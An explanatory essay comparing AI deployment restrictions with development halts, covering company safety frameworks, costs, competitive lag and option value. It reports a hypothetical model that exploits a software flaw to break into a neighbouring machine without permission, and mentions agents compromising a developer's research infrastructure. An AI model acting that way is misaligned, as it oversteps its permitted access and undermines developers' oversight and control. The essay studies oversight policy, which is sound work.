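# Restricting AI deployment and halting AI development: cost, reversibility and credibility

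## What it means to restrict deployment and to halt development

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and test them for dangerous capabilities. Each company has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or halts. When a model fails a test, the company can keep developing it but limit who may use it, or stop developing it. Announcements of these two measures tend to sound alike, but the measures protect against different dangers and require very different actions from the company.

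In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model for four months and plans to launch it in three weeks. Evaluators place the model in a sealed test network and ask it to repair a broken database. The model finds an unreported software flaw, uses it to break into a neighbouring machine without permission, and repairs the database from there. The developer now has two worries. The first is misuse risk, which is the risk that people use a model to do serious harm. A customer could direct the same skill at a hospital or a bank. The model also used the skill without anyone asking, which points to misalignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions and does serious harm.

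Suppose the developer restricts deployment by cancelling the public launch and instead giving forty security companies access under contract. Work inside the company continues much as before. The training team keeps working, several thousand engineers still use the model for coding, and copies of it help write the software that will train its successor.

Suppose instead that the developer halts development. It stops the training run and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. It cuts off the engineers' access and moves the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, into storage that nobody may open without the board's consent. The developer also cancels the launch, but only because it has nothing left to launch.

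### The two responses and their forms

A deployment restriction limits who outside the developer may use a model, or what they may use it for, while the developer keeps the model and may go on using and training it. The developer can withhold release altogether or admit only selected users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, on the grounds that the people who get the model will not use it for severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company skip a full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. A developer can also release a model to everyone but block certain functions, so that it refuses to write attack code, for example. Finally, a developer can withdraw a model that is already public. Withdrawal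 works only while the developer controls all the copies, so it cannot undo a release of downloadable weights.

A development halt stops the training, testing or internal use of a model or class of models, whether or not the developer plans to release them. Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, above all for research and coding. The smallest halt pauses one training run, and even that pause can be partial because frontier training has stages. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). In reinforcement learning (RL) training, it then attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it based on how its attempts score. A developer can pause either stage while continuing the other. A pause of all frontier training covers every training run for the developer's most capable models. A stop to internal use prevents the developer's people and programs from using a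 model, whether or not its training is finished. Locking away the model's weights makes this stop harder to evade, because nobody can then run the model.

The two responses are independent, since a developer can stop training a model that customers still use, or keep training a model that it withholds from all customers. A description of a specific case also needs the trigger, which is the condition meant to set off the response, and the scope, which is the set of models, training runs and activities that the response covers.

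### Why misuse and misalignment tend to draw different responses

Restricting deployment protects against misuse better than it protects against misalignment. If the danger is what a terrorist or criminal could do with a model, a developer can prevent most of the harm by keeping the model away from such people. The remaining risks are theft of the weights and the occasional malicious employee, and good security deals with much of that, so training can continue. A misaligned model can do damage wherever it runs with enough access. During training and internal use, it runs among the developer's own code, computers and unreleased models, where limiting customer access offers no protection. OpenAI's lists of possible safeguards reflect this difference. For malicious users, the company lists refusals, usage monitoring and customer vetting. For a misaligned model, it lists evidence that the model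 cannot act alone or has sound values, oversight of its actions, and system designs that deny it the means to act. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that its mitigations for the two risks differ because different kinds of deployment could lead to severe harm in each case. This reasoning suggests that a developer should stop running a misaligned model if it cannot make the model safe to run.

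### How current frameworks divide the two

That is the logic. The published texts follow it only loosely.

METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, keeps a comparison of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies and picks out nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- mitigations at deployment
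- conditions for halting deployment plans
- conditions for halting development plans
- testing that draws out a model's full abilities
- the timing of tests
- accountability
- updates to the policy

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies have both. Naver, Amazon and xAI have only the deployment condition, Magic and NVIDIA have only the development condition, and Cohere has neither. The difference is too small to show that companies are more willing to promise to restrict deployment than to halt development. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also since replaced the policies that METR reviewed.

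#### OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In each it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of threat without ready precedent. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the group's recommendations.

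The High threshold in OpenAI's framework mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but may continue developing the model under suitable security. The Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. It comes with a halt promise, a statement made in advance that development will stop if a named condition is met. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

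That promise applies to all three areas, so a model that could help an expert create a new pathogen, which is a misuse risk, would trigger a halt just as a self-improving model would. OpenAI bases its responses mainly on how dangerous the capability is, and only secondarily on who would do the harm. Read literally, the promise requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so if the company wrote its Critical standard ahead of time, the promise would never require it to stop. The only remaining constraint would then be the separate duty to have working safeguards during development.

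Internal use gets less attention. At the High level, cybersecurity is the only tracked category for which OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For High self-improvement, it requires only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the text, objects that no other category has such a trigger. That is fair for the three tracked categories, but OpenAI also asks for a report on misalignment safeguards in connection with long-range autonomy, which it lists as a subject for research.

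In this version, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because it thought that Astra, an upcoming model, might already have reached that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and said that a framework to codify this requirement was in progress. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the 2025 text.

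OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. Under this framework, the company will not deploy a model that poses excessive risk unless further measures reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. OpenAI does not say that unacceptable risk would also put development in doubt, though one can infer it, and it applies the framework to internally deployed models only "in some cases". When announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

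#### Meta

Meta used to have the bluntest halt promise of the three. Its earlier Frontier AI Framework said that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a table of measures. The replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, repeats the sentence without the words "stop development", so only the commitment to apply the table of measures remains. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which introduced the new version on 8 April, called it "significantly updated and more rigorous".

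Meta's new text still contains a kind of commitment to halt. Near the start, the company states that, for a model that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, it would "deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Development would therefore stop if the safeguards were not in place. This is a weaker promise, though, because it leaves open what happens to a run already under way. In the same revision, Meta added loss of control, the area closest to misalignment risk, to the chemical, biological and cyber risks it already covered. The timing is odd, because loss of control is the risk that best justifies the plain wording Meta removed from that sentence.

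Release decisions are clearer. Meta assigns each model a risk threshold, which determines what measures must be in place before anyone may consider deploying it.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version on the company's *Frontier safety* page in late July. The framework groups its rules by risk, with misuse in one group and misalignment and machine-learning research and development (a model's ability to do AI research) in the other. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, points out that earlier versions separated misalignment from machine-learning research and development.

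If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind must judge that its deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring, have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It requires this "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". If a model crosses a threshold in AI research or misalignment, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment", but still not further development. The only condition on continued training is that the model's weights are adequately secured, and the company may judge its security adequate because it matches the protection others give to similar models. If it judged its security inadequate, further development would fail its test of acceptable risk. This implies that development would have to stop, though the company doesn't state this in its rules for accepting risk.

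Google DeepMind's response to misalignment risk therefore falls between restricting deployment and halting development. It extends deployment restrictions to the developer's own riskiest uses of its models, while training continues.

### Two hard cases

A developer might withhold a model from all customers for a year while four thousand employees use it daily and even more copies of it work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The model would look shelved to the public, but under the definitions above, the developer has imposed the strictest kind of deployment restriction without halting development.

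Companies define deployment differently. Meta counts internal deployment as one type of deployment, alongside limited, controlled, closed and open releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. At that stage, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press account of the post. If two companies each used a model only internally, the statement "we have not deployed this model" could therefore be true at one and false at the other. Withholding a model from release for a year does a good deal to reduce misuse risk but much less to reduce misalignment risk, since the model spends that year inside the company, where it could do the developer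 most harm. The developer also keeps the model's research value, its contribution to building successor models.

The second case is a "pause" with exceptions. A developer announces that it has paused training. Its largest run is idle, but dozens of smaller runs continue, and some of them test the data and methods that the large run will use when it resumes. This counts as a halt, because a halt may cover a single model or class of models, but it covers only the large run. Whether it slows the developer depends on whether the large run would otherwise have gone ahead that month (a run still waiting for chips has not been paused) and on how much the smaller runs advance the same project. A developer that announces a pause without stating its scope tells outsiders very little. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause with a stated scope.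 In August 2026, the company paused only those internal activities with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements.

### The claim to test

The argument for trusting restrictions over halts concerns credibility, meaning how far outsiders have reason to expect a developer to keep a promise when doing so requires a sacrifice. Whether the promised act would protect anyone is a separate question. With the imagined model, a developer could fully keep a promise to restrict deployment and still leave a misaligned system uncontained among its own engineers.

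1. **A deployment restriction is cheaper.** The developer gives up some customers or some functions and keeps the model, so it has less to gain by breaking its word.
2. **A deployment restriction is easier to undo.** The developer can act on early and uncertain evidence, because it can reopen access if the alarm proves false. It can reopen access just as easily when the alarm was right.
3. **A deployment restriction is easier to see.** Customers notice whether they can use a model, while a training run goes on behind closed doors. The restriction has greater observability: outsiders can tell, without relying on the developer's word, whether it is in force.

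*Conclusion:* outsiders have more reason to trust a developer's promise to restrict deployment than its promise to halt development.

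## What each response costs the developer

The case for trusting restrictions more than halts starts with cost. A halt costs the developer more than a restriction, and the difference depends on what the developer earns, what it spends on computing power and how much its models contribute to its own research.

Outsiders had few figures on how these responses affect developers until October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. By then, OpenAI had released some data on how its halt that summer affected its research. Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves.

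### A ledger for each response

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a week from its current model, and a new model would raise that to $112 million. If the developer withholds the new model, most customers keep paying for the old one. The restriction costs $12 million a week in sales, minus what the developer would have spent to serve those extra sales. The developer's own engineers keep using the new model and lose nothing.

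If the developer instead halts and locks the new model away, it loses the same $12 million a week and also the model's research value. The engineers can go back to the old model, so the research loss is also only the difference between the two models, which is the extra work the new one would have done.

Sometimes a halt doesn't reduce sales at first. If the developer stops training a model that was eight months from launch, customers notice nothing until the launch date passes.

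| | Deployment restriction | Development halt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Loses the extra sales the new model would have brought | Same loss if the halt delays a launch, otherwise none at first |
| Research value | Keeps it | Loses what the model would have added over the models still in use inside |
| Computing power | Frees serving capacity for other models or research | Leaves chips idle unless other work can take them |
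| Staff | Researchers carry on | Researchers change projects, wait or leave |
| Investors | See slower growth in sales now | See slower growth later, and may doubt the next model |
| Position against rivals | Rivals may win customers | Rivals may also catch up or pull ahead in capability |

A restriction costs the developer less than a halt if the halt covers the same model for the same length of time and also delays its launch, because the halt then carries every cost of the restriction and adds more. Real choices seldom meet these conditions. A restriction can last for months, a halt may cover only one kind of training, and the two may apply to different models.

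### Revenue

Withholding a single model can be cheap for a company with more customers than it can serve. Anthropic, for example, has long had more demand than computing power and runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If such a company withholds its newest model, it can use the same chips to run older models for waiting customers. It loses the new model's higher price or better efficiency but keeps most of the revenue.

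A developer can reduce its losses further by restricting only some functions. In September 2026, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and prepared to sell the rest of the model widely. It still expected its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Withholding a whole model gets more expensive with time. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This shows how quickly sales move to newer models, though Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue without them, because many of the buyers were existing customers who had switched from older models.

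Competitors also catch up while a developer withholds a model. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by TechCentral.ie. A model withheld for four months may therefore face free competitors of similar strength when it goes on sale. Prices also fall during the delay. Morningstar, an investment research company, calculated that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance had dropped 97% since the end of 2024. A developer that launches late therefore cannot make up for the sales it missed by charging the old price.

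### Research value

Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic* (2026), a PitchBook analyst note, relays the company's claims that more than 80% of its production code now goes through Claude, its family of models, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021 to 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and has a commercial interest in high ones.

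OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the same change in terms of working hours. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers.

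Those hours are not equal to human hours. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI itself warns that the amount of code its teams generate is hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

The figure that matters here is how much research would slow if the engineers had to return to the model they used a few months earlier. Neither company has published it. Indirect evidence suggests that the slowdown would be modest for now. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining, meaning that each improvement in AI doesn't speed up research enough to produce the next one without a growing supply of chips and people. If that is right, a developer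 that halts loses some speed, but it doesn't miss out on progress that would otherwise keep accelerating by itself. Halting development rather than restricting deployment would then set the developer back less than talk of self-improving AI suggests. That difference may grow, since Anthropic's measure rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, and even a flawed measure that moves so far probably reflects some real change.

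#### How developers divide their computing power

Spending is better evidence than code counts, because a company that overrates its own research loses money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up to $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, the share spent on serving customers was as high as 44%. Anthropic shifted its spending towards research while its revenue grew fourteenfold.

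A deployment restriction affects the smaller part of Anthropic's chip use, while a halt of all frontier work would affect the larger part. The research share of that use does not show how much a single model contributes, though, because it combines the cost of training new models with the cost of using existing ones.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan would see its best model's usefulness for research as its most valuable asset, and a long halt as a threat to the whole business.

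#### What a misaligned model is worth

A model that has acted against its developer is a poor research assistant, however capable it is. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors that misaligned behaviour in internal use "could undermine" its work, including safety research, and could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. If engineers have to check every line the model writes, or cannot check its work well enough, the model's research value may fall below that of the weaker model it replaced, and could even be negative.

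The cost of a halt depends on the danger that prompts it. A model that is dangerous only because criminals might use it still does reliable work for its developer, so halting it sacrifices more than halting a misaligned model would. The managers who decide will see this lower cost only if they believe the evidence of misalignment. If they think the alarm is false, they will expect to lose as much as they would by halting an aligned model.

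### Idle computing power and the price of safeguards

Developers rent most of their chips under long contracts, so a halt saves little money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Some contracts are looser. Tom's Hardware found that from early 2027 Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice, but that notice period is far longer than a two-week halt.

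Idling all the capacity Anthropic devotes to research, training and internal use would cost roughly $460 million every two weeks. This estimate is based on its first-half spending on those uses, which came to at least $5.93 billion over 181 days.

In practice, the developer would put much of the computing power freed by a halt to other uses. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or nearly seven dollars of revenue per dollar spent. If it had moved a tenth of two weeks' research capacity to waiting customers at that average rate, it would have taken in about $310 million. The true figure would be lower, because not every research chip suits customer traffic and the last customers in the queue may pay less than the average. Still, the estimate shows that a developer short of computing power can profitably use the chips freed by a halt.

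OpenAI's figures show the same movement between research projects. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran code for training. RL computing fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In August, the company put a narrower limit on Astra. In the following week, the allocation of GPUs (the chips used for training) to Astra-class RL work fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

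OpenAI says that most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August served to test security improvements, so not all of the following week's drop came from ordinary research. The contrast between the two measures is still useful, because shutting down a service that every project relied on left teams with few alternatives, while limiting one class of models left them with many. OpenAI similarly concluded that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive.

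#### What OpenAI said its safeguards cost

OpenAI's best-known statement about cost concerns safeguards more than the halt itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that meeting higher security standards for its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total for either. A developer that wants to look responsible has a reason to stress both, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of their size.

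Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimate the computing cost of investigating the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, at between $4 million and $15 million. That is small compared with the cost of idle research chips. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and RL training involves a lot of it. The overhead applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also points out.

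Even so, a permanent overhead can take more computing from research than a short halt. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its research computing, the 20% overhead on that quarter would use about 5% of the research budget. Over a year, this equals the computing lost in a complete halt of two and a half weeks. Monitoring everything would be equivalent to a halt of nearly nine weeks. OpenAI hasn't said what share it monitors.

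A developer that restricts deployment still has to pay for monitoring. In the system card for Astra, the safety report it issued with the model, OpenAI says that it also monitors all outside use in which Astra works with tools, "with significant compute cost". An accurate comparison therefore separates the cost of safeguards, which a cautious developer pays under either response, from the cost of halting development.

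### Staff, investors and rivals

Most of OpenAI's researchers seem to have kept working during the halt that summer. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued, and by OpenAI's own count the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. A six-month halt of all frontier work would be harder on them. People who joined a company to train the most capable models could leave for a rival that still trains them, and would take their knowledge with them. No developer has tried a halt of that length, so nobody knows how many would leave. A company that refuses to stop may also lose employees who fear a catastrophe, and Anthropic acknowledges that such fears exist "within our organization".

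If investors took a halt as a sign of slower growth, the drop in the developer's valuation could be the largest cost. In mid-August, shareholders were suggesting a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. TechCentral.ie reports that expectations fell to around $1.5 trillion after the company's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Neither a halt nor a restriction caused that fall, and share prices move for many reasons. But half a trillion dollars is about a thousand times the cost of leaving research chips idle for two weeks.

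How much shareholders' objections to a halt would trouble the managers depends on who can remove them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company will generally elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders could therefore sell their shares in protest, but they could not easily overrule the halt.

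Rivals can harm a developer more than its shareholders can. A developer that stops alone bears all the losses and gives its rivals time to advance. When OpenAI announced its halt in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Anthropic tells its own investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

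### Does the cost of a halt compound?

Whether a short stop in AI development grows into a large disadvantage later, as people often say, depends on what one measures.

If the speed of a developer's progress depends only on the point it has reached, then stopping everything for a time *T* and restarting from the same point delays all its later progress by *T*. A developer that stops for two weeks in March reaches in mid-June the level it would have reached at the start of the month, and its level for the following June is also two weeks late. This remains true when AI speeds up its own development, because the developer restarts with the same models and the same rate of acceleration it had when it stopped.

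The gap in capability is another matter. METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, where the length of the task is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that this length doubles roughly every four months, which makes eightfold growth a year. If a rival never stops, its capability after *t* years is

C(t) = C₀ × 8ᵗ

and the halted developer's is

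C(t − T) = C₀ × 8ᵗ⁻ᵀ

After the halt, the rival's model can manage tasks 8ᵀ times as long as the halted developer's model can, where T is the length of the halt in years. That ratio stays constant, but the difference in hours keeps growing. If the rival's model can manage 16-hour tasks when a two-week halt ends, the halted developer's can manage 14.8-hour tasks. A year later, the figures are 128 hours and about 118 hours, so the gap has grown from just over one hour to nearly ten, although the lag is still two weeks.

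The gap looks less alarming on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. The best score has risen at a steady rate of about 15 points a year, so the gap in points stays fixed.

| Everything stops for | Rival's task length, relative to the halted developer's | Gap on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.08 times | 0.6 points |
| 7 weeks | 1.3 times | 2.0 points |
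| 6 months | 2.8 times | 7.5 points |

The table includes seven weeks because the median lead on Epoch's index has been about that long. A developer with a typical lead could stop for two weeks and still be ahead. If it stopped for six months, it would fall more than four months behind the rival it used to lead, and open models, which trail by about four months, could also overtake it. A halt therefore harms a developer's position much more once it outlasts the lead, and a developer that was level with its rivals would start falling behind immediately.

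#### What makes the lag longer or shorter

The calculation makes two assumptions that are not quite true: that the halt doesn't affect the rival's progress, and that nothing reaches the halted developer from outside.

Rivals can lengthen the lag by winning customers. Those customers bring revenue, which buys computing power, and their use of the rival's product shows the rival where the product fails. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so the customers who moved first were probably those with cheap tasks. A rival may also hire away researchers whom a halt has left with little to do. The lag compounds only when the rival's growth speeds up or the halted developer's slows down, as happens in each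 of these cases.

By contrast, OpenAI's recent halt seems unlikely to have driven customers away. The company went without some RL training for two weeks during the halt in July and August, and daily use of Codex, its programming tool, rose tenfold from early August to late October, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Usage might have grown even faster without the halt.

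Hardware shortens the lag because chips ordered a year or more ago keep arriving during a halt, so the developer restarts with more computing power than it had when it stopped. As an extreme case, suppose that progress depended only on computing power and that deliveries tripled every year. A two-week halt would lose two weeks of work at today's scale. A year later, the developer could do that work in less than five days, so its lag would have shrunk to less than five days. The actual lag lies between this case and a fixed two weeks, since progress also depends on ideas and earlier models. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the feedback loops cannot yet sustain themselves, outside supplies such as chips matter more and the lag should shrink faster.

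Knowledge from rivals also shortens the time a developer needs to catch up. Rivals publish papers, their former employees talk, and a new product shows that a result is possible. A developer that has fallen behind can therefore skip some of the leader's failed experiments. Open models stay only about four months behind, which suggests that much of this knowledge spreads, though their makers may also be working things out for themselves.

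A developer seldom stops all its work. When OpenAI moved most of Astra's lost computing to other models, it gave up some progress on Astra but made some on the others. A partial halt of length *T* causes a lag shorter than *T* if the other work later helps the halted model.

### When a restriction costs more than a halt

AI developers use revenue to pay for computing power. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic spent 251% of its sales on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first reported operating profit, of just under $1 billion. A developer that funds its research through sales can damage that research by withholding products for too long.

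By a rough estimate, withholding a new model for more than seven or eight weeks would cost Anthropic more than releasing it and halting all research computing for two weeks. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the new model would have raised sales by a tenth. Withholding it would cost about $1.7 billion a quarter in revenue, or $1.1 billion after deducting serving costs, partner fees and marketing at the rates of the first half of the year. The net loss is about $85 million a week. In a two-week halt, the idle chips would cost about $460 million, and the next model, if equally lucrative, would arrive two weeks late, at a cost of another $170 million. The halt would therefore cost about $630 million.

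The tenth is an invented figure, and the result is sensitive to it. If the new model would have added a third to sales, the restriction would cost more than the halt after about three and a half weeks. The calculation also leaves out delays to later models if the lag lasted, and any customers who left for good. Still, it shows that a restriction is not always the cheaper choice.

Withdrawing every model from sale would be far more serious. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic charges customers mostly by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and it warns that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. The company has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives.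 Without sales, the cash would cover those five deals for about fifteen months. A developer with large cash reserves can survive a short halt or withdrawal, but it cannot pay for research indefinitely without customers.

The premise that restricting deployment is cheaper than halting development therefore holds under certain conditions:

- The restriction and the halt cover the same model and last about equally long.
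- Older models can keep most of the customers in the meantime.
- The restricted model does much better work inside the company than the one before it, and the developer can trust that work.
- The halt is broad enough that staff and chips can't simply move to another model.

OpenAI's limits on Astra in August did not meet the last condition, so they probably cost the company less than the word "halt" implies. A model withheld for a year would fail the second condition once open models caught up with it. The third condition is the most awkward for the argument because it is easiest to meet when the danger is misuse and hardest when the model is misaligned, which is when a halt would protect people most.

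## How easily each response can be undone

The case for trusting restrictions also assumes that a developer can undo a restriction more easily than a halt, and so can impose one on early and uncertain evidence. People who call a response reversible may mean any of three things:

- The developer can lift the response quickly.
- The developer can recover what the response cost.
- Someone can repair the harm that the response was meant to prevent, if it happens anyway.

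Ending a response often doesn't undo its effects. A developer can end a halt in an afternoon, but it can't recover the weeks it lost. Some harms are also easier to undo than others. If an attacker scrambles a company's files, the company can often restore them from backups, but deaths from an engineered disease are permanent.

### Lifting a response and recovering its cost

A developer that runs a model on its own computers uses accounts and permissions to control who has access. It can lift a restriction by adding customers to an approved list or switching off a filter. It can also restore access in stages, for example from forty companies to four hundred, and withdraw it again if something goes wrong.

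Restarting a training run takes more work. A checkpoint usually holds the model's weights and the state of the training process, including its place in the data, so the run can continue almost as if it had never stopped. But the developer also needs engineers who know the run and enough chips, which other projects may have taken over. RL training also requires the simulated workplaces in which the model attempts its tasks, and these may have caused the problem that led to the halt. OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access before it resumed frontier training in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

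A checkpoint also preserves the model's faults. Suppose the model that broke into a neighbouring machine developed this behaviour during its four months of training. Restarting from the latest checkpoint brings the behaviour back, so the developer must train it out or return to an earlier checkpoint. If tests on older checkpoints show that the behaviour first appeared after two months, going back throws away two months of computing, which could cost far more than the halt. Even then, the tendency may have been present earlier without showing up in the tests.

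Restarting development does not by itself recover the computing time, researchers or lead lost during a halt. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the loss but by no means all of it (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

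A restriction has lasting costs too, since a customer who has signed a two-year contract with a rival will not come back the day access reopens.

### When a pause is worth paying for

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open long before anyone applied it to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible land development. A planner can build on wild land later but cannot restore it after building, and will know more next year about what the land is worth in each state. Comparing average benefits today therefore undervalues waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar idea for firms deciding whether to build a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two versions are mathematically the same. Applied to a developer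 deciding whether to proceed with a model, the formula is:

Option value = E[max(proceed, stop)] − max(E[proceed], E[stop])

E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The formula is the value of choosing after the information arrives minus the value of choosing before. The difference can never be negative, because a developer that knows more can still make the choice it would have made without the information.

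Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a model is misaligned, but the developer thinks there is a 90% chance of a false alarm. If the alarm is false, finishing and using the model will earn $200 million. If it is true, proceeding will cause $1.5 billion of irreparable damage. The developer can proceed now, or halt for a few weeks at a cost of $40 million while investigators find out for certain.

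| | Alarm false (90%) | Alarm true (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | +$200m | −$1,500m | +$30m |
| Halt, investigate, then decide | +$160m | −$40m | +$140m |

Proceeding gains $30 million on average, and halting first gains $110 million more. The option value, which is the most the developer should pay for the pause, is $150 million. This equals the expected damage avoided (10% of $1.5 billion). The profit from a safe model does not affect this figure, as long as proceeding would still be the better choice without more information. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) cites the general result as the "bad news principle", which holds that the value of waiting to commit depends only on the outcome one would regret.

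The example assumes a perfect investigation, which no real one is. If the investigation caught only half of misaligned models, the pause would be worth $75 million, still more than its $40 million cost. If it caught fewer than about 27%, the developer would do better to proceed. If it revealed nothing, the developer would lose the $40 million.

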